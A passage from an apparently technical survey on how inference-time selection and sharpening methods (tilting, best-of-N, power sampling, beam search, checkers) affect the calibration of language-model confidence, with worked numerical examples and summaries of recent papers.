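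Suppose a calibrated base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model's evidence favours the first by a factor of 2. The odds rise from 1.5 to 3, so the calibrated probability is 0.75. If β is a third of its correct value, the tilt cubes the factor to 8, the odds become 12, and the probability is 0.92, which is overconfident by 0.17.

The stronger tilt is still more accurate if the system samples its answer from the tilted distribution. With the calibrated tilt, the system picks the first answer 75% of the time and is right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. With the factor of 8, it is right 71% of the time. Always picking the first answer would make it right 75% of the time. A developer who tunes β for accuracy will therefore tend to choose a value that makes the tilted probabilities overconfident.

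Developers also choose β for reasons other than calibration. Faria and Smith set it so that QAlign would accept about half of its proposed rewrites, which keeps the chain moving. This gave β = 1 for a reward model trained on maths and 0.5 for a general one, and they used 0.5 on every dataset in the second experiment. Neither value came from comparing probabilities with accuracy. Faria and Smith also interpret the tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior, but the evidence in their version is that a person would prefer the response, so at best the result would be calibrated for preference rather than correctness.

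A verifier that outputs a probability of correctness $s$ comes closer, but $s$ is the wrong reward to put in the exponent. With β = 0.1, an answer's weight is multiplied by 1.49 whether $s$ rises from 0.50 to 0.54 or from 0.95 to 0.99. But the odds of correctness rise by a factor of 1.17 in the first case and 5.2 in the second. Using the log-odds $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ as the reward, with β = 1, would remove this mismatch if the verifier is calibrated and its evidence is not already reflected in the model's probabilities.

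The right weight can even be negative. If a reward model picks one of $K$ answers, is right with probability $q$ and otherwise picks each wrong answer equally often, its choice deserves an odds factor of

$$\frac{q\,(K-1)}{1-q}$$

With four answers, the factor is 7 when the reward model is right 70% of the time, 1 when it is right 25% of the time (chance), and below 1 when it does worse than that. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tested this with artificial rewards of known accuracy and a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. They used 200 questions to fit one weight for the base model's log-probability and another for the reward. Once the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing on that test, the best weight for the reward was negative. Because they chose the weights to maximise accuracy, the experiment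 shows which direction to tilt but not whether the resulting probabilities were calibrated.

Language models don't necessarily apply this rule when the evidence is in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions. In three small reasoning models, the hints acted much like a tilt, raising the log-odds of the suggested answer while leaving the ratios among the other answers' probabilities roughly the same. Two models were also tested with prompts that stated the source's accuracy. Both favoured the suggested answer even when the source was described as never right, or as right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance. The experiment used hints instead of rewards, but the result is a reason for caution about methods such as TPO, which put feedback in the prompt.

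### Best-of-N as a tilt

Best-of-N reweights responses by rank. Let $F(r)$ be the share of the base model's responses with a reward of at most $r$. If no two responses tie, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response with reward $r$ by

$$N\,F(r)^{N-1}$$

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares this expression with the exponential weight of the tilted distribution. The two match only if $\log F(r)$ is linear in reward, which it isn't when rewards are normally distributed. The rank-based factor also never exceeds N. With 100 samples, a response whose base probability is one in a million cannot rise above one in ten thousand, whereas a strong enough tilt could make it almost certain.

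Faria and Smith get from best-of-N to a tilt in three steps. They assume that the rewards for a prompt follow a mixture of two bell curves, a pattern they observed among responses to individual maths questions. They approximate the highest of N rewards by a Gumbel distribution, the standard limit for the maximum of many draws from a bell curve. Then they choose the β that makes the most likely reward the same under the tilt as under best-of-N:

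$$\beta^*(N) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\ln N_d}-\dfrac{\ln\ln N_d+\ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln N_d}}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the bell curve that dominates the high rewards, and $N_d$ is the number of samples expected from it. If all the samples come from that curve, a reward one standard deviation higher multiplies a response's odds by 3.9 with N = 10, about 11 with N = 100 and 23 with N = 1,000. If only half of 100 samples come from it, the factor is about 8.

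The approximation matches the most likely reward but not the spread around it. The tilt leaves the standard deviation of the rewards at $s$, while the highest of 100 rewards has a standard deviation of only about 0.4$s$. The odds factors also agree in only part of the range. For N = 100, the exact formula gives a factor of 8.5 in favour of a response at three standard deviations above the mean over a response at two, fairly close to the tilt's 11. Between four and three standard deviations, the factor is just 1.14, because 100 draws rarely include two such responses to choose between.

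The total change from the base model grows slowly with N. Aminian and colleagues cite an upper bound of $\ln N - 1 + 1/N$ on the KL divergence between best-of-N and the base model, which is 1.2 for N = 8, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

None of these formulas includes the reward model's accuracy. If one standard deviation of reward justifies only a factor of 2 as evidence, the tilt that approximates best-of-100 uses a factor of about 11, so its β is about 3.4 times too small. Treating the tilted probability as confidence would then make the system overconfident.

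### Checkers that pass or fail an answer

Optimisation can also leave confidence too low. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and reports 30% confidence. If it samples eight independent answers and a perfect checker selects a correct one whenever there is one, the probability that the selected answer is correct is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. The reported 30% is accurate for a single sample but 64 percentage points too low for the selected answer.

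Now suppose the checker passes every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 responses, 30 right ones and 14 wrong ones pass on average. If the system returns a random response that passed, the answer is right 30/44 = 68% of the time. More samples make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change this percentage.

| Candidates | Accuracy with a perfect checker | Accuracy when 20% of wrong answers pass |
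|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 61% |
| 8 | 94% | 68% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 68% |

Bayes' rule gives the same limit. A right answer is five times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a pass raises the odds from 3:7 to 15:7, or 68%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the general argument: resampling cannot reduce the chance that a wrong answer passes, so an imperfect checker caps accuracy at any compute budget. If the base model is right with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of wrong answers pass, the cap for a checker that passes every right answer is

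$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The probability that a passing answer is right therefore depends on the base model's accuracy on the question. With $f = 0.2$, this probability is 98% if the base model's accuracy is 90%, but only 36% if its accuracy is 10%. A system that reported 68% confidence after every pass would be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

The rate of false passes can also vary between models. Stroebl and colleagues tested models on two sets of programming problems whose tests miss some errors. They found a strong link between a model's single-try accuracy and its false-positive rate, with weaker models tending to produce more wrong programs that passed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the link on three programming benchmarks, two of them with expanded tests. A confidence value fitted to one base model's passing answers may therefore be wrong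 for another model with the same checker.

The figures in the table also assume that the model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly. A model could instead have a 60% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest. Its average accuracy would still be 30%, but even a perfect checker could not raise it above 50%. With the imperfect checker, accuracy would level off at 44%, and on questions the model cannot solve, the system would often return a wrong answer that had passed the check. Predicting accuracy after selection therefore requires knowing the base model's chance of success on each question, not just its average.

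With graded scores, accuracy at large N depends on what fraction of the very highest-scoring responses are correct, and that fraction can be lower than the base model's accuracy.

### Power sampling

Power sampling optimises an answer without a reward model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose drawing whole responses from the base distribution raised to a power $\alpha > 1$ and renormalised:

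$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

This makes probable responses more probable and improbable ones less so, an effect known as sharpening. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that it is a tilted distribution whose reward is the model's own log-probability:

$$r(x,y) = \beta(\alpha-1)\log p(y \mid x)$$

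Putting this reward into the tilt gives $p \cdot e^{(\alpha-1)\log p} = p^\alpha$. This multiplies the log-odds between two responses by α.

Because this reward contains no new evidence, sharpening calibrated probabilities makes them overconfident. For example, with α = 4, two responses with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 move to 0.84 and 0.16. If the base probabilities were underconfident, some value of α might correct them, but finding it would require data on which answers are right.

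Sharpening can still raise accuracy a great deal. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes the favourable case, in which the right answer is more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than all the wrong answers together. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, sharpening with α = 4 raises the right answer's probability to 0.92. If the same pattern held across many questions, the sharpened probability would predict the system's accuracy better than the original 0.3.

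In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) identify a condition under which sharpening makes an external reward unnecessary. If correctness rises linearly with a response's average log-probability per token, the most accurate sampler at a given level of diversity is a power distribution. They call this condition "calibration", but it doesn't make the sampler's probabilities match accuracy. The exponent depends only on the required diversity, not on how steeply correctness rises with log-probability.

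Their coding experiments suggest that the condition often fails. They compared ordinary temperature sampling, which the theory recommends when the condition holds, with a decoder that also uses a learned estimate of success. With five attempts per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 38.2% of a set of short Python problems with temperature sampling and 54.5% with the other decoder. The improvement was smaller for two other models (from 59.7% to 66.3%, and from 27.3% to 30.3%).

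### Sharpening whole responses or final answers

The power distribution sharpens the probability of each complete response, including its reasoning. Suppose a base model can give four responses to a question. One ends in a wrong answer and has a probability of 0.4. The other three reach the right answer by different reasoning and have a probability of 0.2 each. The right answer starts with a total of 0.6, and its probability then depends on what the system sharpens:

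| What is sharpened | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Final answers | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

A model might reach the wrong answer through one line of reasoning with probability 0.4, and the right answer through three lines with probability 0.2 each. When α = 2, sharpening whole responses squares each probability separately, which gives the right answer a weight of 0.12 and the wrong one 0.16. Sharpening final answers adds the right answer's three probabilities before squaring, which gives it 0.36 against 0.16. Splitting an answer's probability among several lines of reasoning therefore weakens it only when whole responses are sharpened.

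Lowering the sampling temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens each choice of token without accounting for the continuations that follow. Karan and Du prove that this doesn't produce the power distribution, which favours tokens that lead to a few highly probable continuations over tokens that lead to many less probable ones. They consider this preference valuable for reasoning because it steers the model away from likely tokens that lead to improbable responses. In the example above, however, the same preference leads to the wrong answer.

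Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, compared majority votes over eight ordinary samples with votes over eight power samples at α = 4, using three models and three benchmarks. Power sampling lowered majority-vote accuracy in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In the setting they examined most closely, the total probability of correct responses rose, but the probability of the most likely wrong answer rose more. A single sample was therefore more likely to be right, while a majority vote became less reliable.

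The same α also has very different effects on different questions. For α slightly above 1, Yang, Sun and Ma show that the KL divergence from the base model is approximately

$$\frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

The change is therefore larger for questions whose responses vary more in log-probability. At α = 4, a log-probability gap of 1 between two responses multiplies their odds by 20, while a gap of 10 multiplies them by about ten trillion. Long responses can easily differ by that much, so one exponent is unlikely to give calibrated probabilities across a set of questions.

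Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, sharpen the final-answer probabilities instead:

$$p_\alpha^{\text{marg}}(a \mid x) = \frac{p(a \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

When α is a whole number $K$, $p(a \mid x)^K$ is the probability that $K$ independent samples all give answer $a$. As α grows, the method approaches a majority vote with unlimited samples. It outperformed power sampling on maths and coding benchmarks and ran up to 38 times faster. It does not penalise an answer for having several derivations, but it still treats each repeated sample as new evidence. If the base model's 60% agreement was calibrated, the sharpened figure of 84% is overconfident.

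### Whether samplers reach the power distribution

Computing the power distribution exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so practical methods approximate it. Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites parts of a response, much as QAlign does. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead extends a set of partial responses in parallel, weights them and periodically replaces low-weight ones with copies of others. It reports matching or exceeding the rewriting method's accuracy while running up to 17.6 times as fast.

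In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues challenged the usual explanation for these gains. They found that at realistic budgets, both kinds of sampler mostly search for high-probability responses and don't converge to the power distribution. As α grew, the rewriting method accepted almost any change that raised the probability and rejected nearly everything else. Power-SMC started with 64 partial responses, but within 64 tokens their weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only about eight. By the end, the remaining responses came from six distinct openings. Changing α made little difference to the probabilities of the responses Power-SMC returned.

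They then tested simpler methods that select responses by the base model's own log-probability. One was best-of-16 using the average log-probability per token. Another copied the four most probable of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens. The results on MATH-500 were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
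| Best-of-16 by average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-16 with copying | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |

Low temperature alone accounts for 24 of Power-SMC's 32-point gain on the first model, and the copying method comes within a point of Power-SMC on all three models. Because the two methods have a similar structure, this comparison is better evidence that Power-SMC's exact weights are unnecessary than that search doesn't help.

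To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to approximate it more closely than the samplers had. The trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better than Power-SMC on MATH-500 (78.4%) and on a set of graduate-level science questions (41.0% against 35.8%). The trained Phi model did worse than Power-SMC on MATH-500, at 43.6%. The trained Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses, which have higher total probabilities; the samplers had avoided this because they didn't reach the power distribution. The study covers three fairly small models and two benchmarks, so the benefits of a closer approximation may differ for other models and tasks.

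These results also affect agreement confidence. As with DARWIN, final responses that descend from a few openings may agree only because they share those openings. The fraction of responses that give an answer is then a poor estimate of that answer's probability under the power distribution, and adjusting α cannot reliably correct the estimate if α barely affects the sampler's output.

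## What theory predicts for the score of a selected answer

Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, and part of a high score is usually luck. Confidence estimates based on the score can therefore be miscalibrated for selected answers even if they are calibrated for ordinary samples.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because picking the highest estimate favours options with large positive errors as well as options that are good.

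Write a response's reward score as $r = q + \varepsilon$, where $q$ is its quality and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. Suppose both are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and let $m_N$ be the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For the winner of best-of-N,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{win}}] = m_N\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[q_{\text{win}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{win}}], \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

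The ratio $\rho$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. If quality and error both have variance 1, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. With 16 candidates, $m_N$ is 1.77, so the winning score averages 2.50 but the quality of the selected answer averages only 1.25.

| Candidates | Average winning score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
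| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

In this example, quality and overstatement both keep rising with N, so a system can return better answers while its scores become more inflated. If all 16 responses were equally good, the winning score would still average 1.77, all of it error. An error that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount doesn't add to this inflation, because it doesn't affect which response wins.

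### Shrinkage and rescoring

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. In the example, the expected quality of a response with score $r$ is $\rho r$, or half its score, so a winning score of 2.50 becomes an estimate of 1.25, which is correct on average. The same factor works for any N because, once the winner's score and the two variances are known, the number of rejected candidates adds no information about the winner's quality.

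In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested shrinkage on a related kind of selection. Their system asked a language model for four rewrites of an instruction and compared them on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the winners' average advantage over the other rewrites was 5.0 percentage points larger on those questions than on separate ones. Shrinkage reduced this gap to 0.6 points. The correction was less reliable for any single run, because the estimated shrinkage factor had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

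Multiplying every score by the same positive factor doesn't change their order, so best-of-N still selects the same answer. A correction can change the selection only if it differs between responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. They subtract the network's prediction error from each response's score as a penalty, because they assume the reward model is less reliable for unusual responses. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy at 512 candidates was 7.7 points below its peak with standard best-of-N and 1.5 points below with the penalty. When the penalty alone determined the selection, accuracy fell 1.0 point from a slightly lower peak. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from avoiding unusual responses.

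Another remedy is to score the winner again, which doesn't require knowing the variances. If the new score's error is independent of the old one's, the new score averages 1.25 in the example. But running the same reward model again usually reproduces the same error, and a different reward model may share some of the errors, for instance if both learned from similar data. If the two models share half of the error variance, the second score averages 1.87, which removes only half of the overstatement.

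Hu and Tang could rescore instructions properly because instructions can be tried on new questions. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. An answer to a single question can't be rescored this way because it can't be tried on other questions.

More accurate scoring before selection improves both quality and calibration. Averaging four scores with independent errors for every candidate would cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25. With 16 candidates, the winner's average quality would rise from 1.25 to 1.58, and its score's average overstatement of that quality would fall from 1.25 to 0.39. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) similarly argues for spending more computation on evaluation instead of only on generating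 more candidates.

The size of the correction should depend on how close the leading candidates' scores are. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, construct a confidence interval for the winner's true value that makes a large adjustment when several candidates are close and almost none when one stands out. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that corrections helped when candidates were nearly tied, but that with a clear winner the uncorrected estimate was often more accurate because correcting it added noise.

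### Calibration within and across questions

Shrinkage estimates quality, but score confidence needs a probability. Let $g_x(s)$ be the probability that a response to question $x$ is right if its score is $s$. Suppose the candidates are independent samples and the system chooses among them using only their scores. Then

$$P(\text{winner is right} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_N) = g_x(s_{\text{win}})$$

The other scores determine which response is selected, but they add no information about whether that response is right beyond what its own score gives. A map from scores to the probability of being right that is correct within each question therefore remains correct after selection, for any N. This argument does not apply to methods such as DARWIN and TPO, in which candidates share text or build on one another.

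Developers rarely have enough labelled answers to fit a separate map for every question, so they usually fit one map across many questions. At each score $s$, this map averages $g_x(s)$ across questions, giving more weight to those that produce $s$ more often. Selection changes those weights, so the map can become wrong.

Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of samples right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A scorer passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of ordinary samples, 45% are right and pass, and 15% are wrong and pass, so a sample that passes has a 75% chance of being right.

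A passing answer is right 96% of the time on easy questions but only 25% of the time on hard ones. With ordinary sampling, 70% of passing answers come from easy questions. If the system instead keeps sampling until every question has one passing answer, easy and hard questions count equally, and the accuracy of passing answers falls to about 61%.

With a limited number of candidates, the system might return a random passing response, or any response if none passes:

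| Candidates | Easy questions with a pass | Hard questions with a pass | Accuracy of returned answers that passed | Accuracy of all returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 36% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 97% | 59% | 69% | 55% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 83% | 64% | 59% |
| 8 | 100% | 97% | 61% | 60% |

Overall accuracy rises by 10 points, but the accuracy of passing answers falls by 14. A system that kept reporting 75% confidence for every passing answer would therefore become overconfident.

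Here, the number of rejected candidates helps show how hard the question is, so an answer that passes after more rejections is less likely to be right. If the system samples one response at a time and stops at the first pass, an answer that passes on the first attempt is right 75% of the time, compared with 51% on the second attempt and 34% on the third. Stroebl and colleagues describe the same pattern in programming, where problems that need more attempts tend to be harder and produce more false passes. When they penalised wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computation was free.

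A confidence estimate can use this information if it is computed from all the candidates. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) trains a verifier that processes the candidates together. Its confidence in the answers it chose was better calibrated than that of verifiers that processed each candidate separately.

Developers can also fit the score-to-probability map to selected answers, using the same N as the deployed system. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) does this for score cut-offs meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a target. The experiment used grade-school maths problems, two small Qwen models and two main scorers. Under best-of-32, cut-offs fitted to ordinary samples gave error rates 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four model–scorer pairs. Cut-offs fitted to best-of-32 answers restored the statistical guarantee, but in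 three of the four pairs they accepted at most 0.5% of answers on average. The fitting sets contained only 74 and 122 problems, so larger sets might allow cut-offs that accept more answers.

### How wide a beam search can usefully be

Beam search selects repeatedly while building an answer, so scoring errors can affect every stage. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) analyses one selection among $n$ partial solutions, exactly one of which is right. In its model, the right one is better than each of the others by $\Delta$, and every score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$.

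The score of the right solution has no selection bias, because it is a single draw. The best score among the $n-1$ wrong solutions does, and it averages about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ above their true quality. This bonus equals the quality gap $\Delta$ when the number of candidates is

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In their version of beam search, each of $k$ partial solutions produces $k$ continuations, so $n = k^2$ and the bound on the width is $\hat k = \lfloor\sqrt{\hat n}\rfloor$. If the quality gap equals the standard deviation of the error, $\hat n$ is 2.6 and the width should stay at 1. Doubling the gap allows a width of 2, and tripling it allows a width of 9. A more accurate scorer can therefore support a much wider search.

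Dalal and colleagues describe the bound as conservative and say that wider search may still help. Under their assumptions, selection still does better than chance beyond the bound. With $\Delta = \sigma$ and 16 candidates, far beyond the bound of 2.6, the right solution has the top score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. In this model, a higher score always makes a solution more likely to be right. Selection can reduce accuracy only if high scores systematically go with wrong answers.

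Their experiments compared two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One was the base model's own perplexity, a measure based on the average log-probability of its tokens. The other was a process reward model. Average accuracy was:

| Base model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
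| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The results support the general claim that a better scorer makes wider search more useful. They don't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$. The widest search they ran had a width of 4, and the process reward model was still giving its best results at that width. The losses with perplexity are uncertain, since the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral.

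Selecting for low perplexity also directly raises token-probability confidence. In 25 cases that Dalal and colleagues examined, where the single sample was right and the wide search was wrong, the wrong answer consistently had the better perplexity score. In one case, the right answer scored −6.71 and the wrong one scored −2.84. Wide search selects for higher scores whether or not they lead to right answers, so these cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

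Dalal and colleagues suggest checking the gap between the top two scores before widening a search. In the subject they examined most closely, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections, which suggests that many choices were close to random. They also propose, but did not test, subtracting the expected bonus from the top score. This could correct the reported score, but it would change the choice only if the options also included an answer that had not gone through selection.

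### When stronger selection lowers quality

Suppose we rank all of a base model's responses to one question by reward score. Those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are right, and the rest are wrong. Best-of-N then returns a right answer with probability $0.9^N - 0.5^N$, which peaks at three candidates. The last column shows what happens if the top 1% of responses are right as well:

| Candidates | Accuracy if the top 10% are all wrong | Accuracy if the top 1% are right |
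|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 41% |
| 3 | 60% | 63% |
| 10 | 35% | 44% |
| 25 | 7% | 29% |
| 100 | Below 0.1% | 63% |

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem about how expected true reward changes as selection gets stronger. It covers a broad class of selection rules, including best-of-N, in which a single setting controls the strength of selection. Under these rules, expected true reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call this result the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it allows for reward models that never cause a decline.

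The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but the last column of the table is a counterexample, because accuracy rises, falls and rises again. Best-of-N has at most one turning point if true quality changes direction no more than once as the reward score increases. An average over many questions can have several turning points even if each question has only one.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point and stops there. It needs a sample of responses with both a reward score and a measure of true quality, which might come from a more expensive judge. For best-of-N it works as follows:

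1. Convert each reward score to its percentile $u$ among the base model's responses, from 0 to 1.
2. Estimate the true quality $q(u)$ at each percentile.
3. Find the N at which a small increase in N no longer changes expected quality, and round it to a whole number:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

In the example where the top 10% are all wrong, the solution is 3.2, so HedgeTune would choose three candidates. For soft best-of-N, HedgeTune keeps N fixed and adjusts β until score and true quality are uncorrelated among the answers the method would return. At that point, favouring higher scores a little more no longer improves true quality.

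Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after altering the reward so that, among the highest-scoring responses, it rose as true quality fell. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with roughly 50 or more candidates. They also trained small reward models on preferences derived from a larger one. Some of these showed the rise and fall, and tuning found settings near the peak. The larger reward model served as the measure of true quality, so these experiments do not show whether the selected answers were correct.

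HedgeTune sets how strongly to select but doesn't correct the winner's score. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and error, quality never falls as N grows, so HedgeTune finds no turning point and the overstatement grows without limit. Even where HedgeTune does limit N, the winning score may still be too high. A developer could also use the labelled responses that HedgeTune requires to help fit a map from scores to probabilities for the chosen N.

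### Using the distribution of scores to set caution

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule for each prompt without needing true-quality labels for that prompt. They scale reward scores to lie between 0 and 1 and describe how many responses come close to the maximum:

$$P(1 - r \le u) \approx u^{1/\kappa}$$

With $\kappa = 0.25$, 1 response in 10,000 scores above 0.9, compared with 56% of responses with $\kappa = 4$. Hsu and colleagues describe the score distribution as light-tailed when $\kappa$ is small and heavy-tailed when it is large. "Heavy-tailed" usually refers instead to a distribution with no upper limit in which extreme values are unusually frequent.

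They analyse an upper bound on regret, the true reward lost relative to the best possible policy. When high scores are rare, the bound favours exponential weights, as in soft best-of-N, because weaker weighting would seldom pick the few high-scoring responses. When many responses score near the maximum, it favours weights that rise only linearly with the score, as in the cautious method InferenceTimePessimism. Choosing the top score then gains little reward and increases the risk of picking a response whose score is high because of error.

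Their method, Best-of-Tails, moves between these two kinds of weight:

$$w(r) = \left[1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{r}{\beta}\right]^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight $\exp(r/\beta)$, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is linear. With β = 0.1, a response scoring 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.7 times under the linear one. The method estimates $\kappa$ from roughly the top $\sqrt{N}$ scores and sets

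$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

where $\kappa_0$ is a constant, usually the median $\kappa$ across prompts. It then picks one response at random in proportion to the weights.

Hsu and colleagues tested three base models and four reward models on maths and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 candidates. Exponential weighting and best-of-N typically improved accuracy and then reduced it, while linear weighting stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peak accuracy than linear weighting and avoided the later decline.

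The theory gives less support for the rule than these results do. It compares upper bounds, and the strategy with the smaller upper bound may not have the smaller regret. The bounds also depend on the reward model's average error over ordinary responses, which does not measure how reliable its highest scores are. Two reward models could produce the same distribution of scores for a prompt even if one ranks right answers highest and the other ranks them lowest. Best-of-Tails would estimate the same $\kappa$ for both and apply the same degree of caution.

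Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate of $\kappa$ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters, as they did for Faria and Smith's maths questions.

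## Experiments on whether reward models favour confident wording

Reward model errors that depend on wording systematically affect how the selected answer is worded, while random errors inflate the winning score without this effect. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, best-of-N will tend to return answers that express more confidence, whether or not they are correct more often. Researchers test for this bias by changing only the confidence expressed in a response and comparing the scores.

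### Random confidence scores on identical answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each response and explained the 0-to-10 scale in the prompt. They picked the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The main test covered ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO, a language model trained directly on preferences, whose token probabilities imply a reward.

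| Condition | Responses compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen and rejected, without confidence scores | Chosen response usually wins |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen with low confidence, rejected with high | Rejected response wins much more often |
| Chosen with confidence | The same chosen response with high and low confidence | High confidence usually wins |
| Rejected with confidence | The same rejected response with high and low confidence | High confidence usually wins |

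The last two conditions are the most informative because the two responses differ only in a random number, so a preference for the higher one cannot reflect better content. Leng and colleagues found the same preference in every other reward model they tested. Its strength varied between models, and it was weaker when they removed the instruction about confidence from the prompt. They counted how often each version won, which shows the direction of the bias but not how much a higher number raises the reward.

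### Training against the bias

To correct the bias, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned existing reward models on responses with random high ($h$) and low ($l$) confidence scores. With $y_c$ and $y_r$ again the chosen and rejected responses, their calibrated reward-modelling loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRM}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,h)-r(x,y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_r,l)-r(x,y_r,h)\big)$$

The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of a chosen response and lowers the score of a rejected one. Where the source data included quality ratings, the training set included only pairs with clearly different ratings, because two maths solutions in a pair might reach the same answer by different reasoning. After this training, the reward models scored the low-confidence version of rejected responses higher than the high-confidence version. The Llama-based model still separated chosen from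 rejected responses about as well as before.

They then used the corrected reward models to train language models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates a model's weights to raise its reward. They call this version PPO-M. A second version, PPO-C, keeps the original reward model but removes the confidence line before scoring. It then adjusts the score:

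$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

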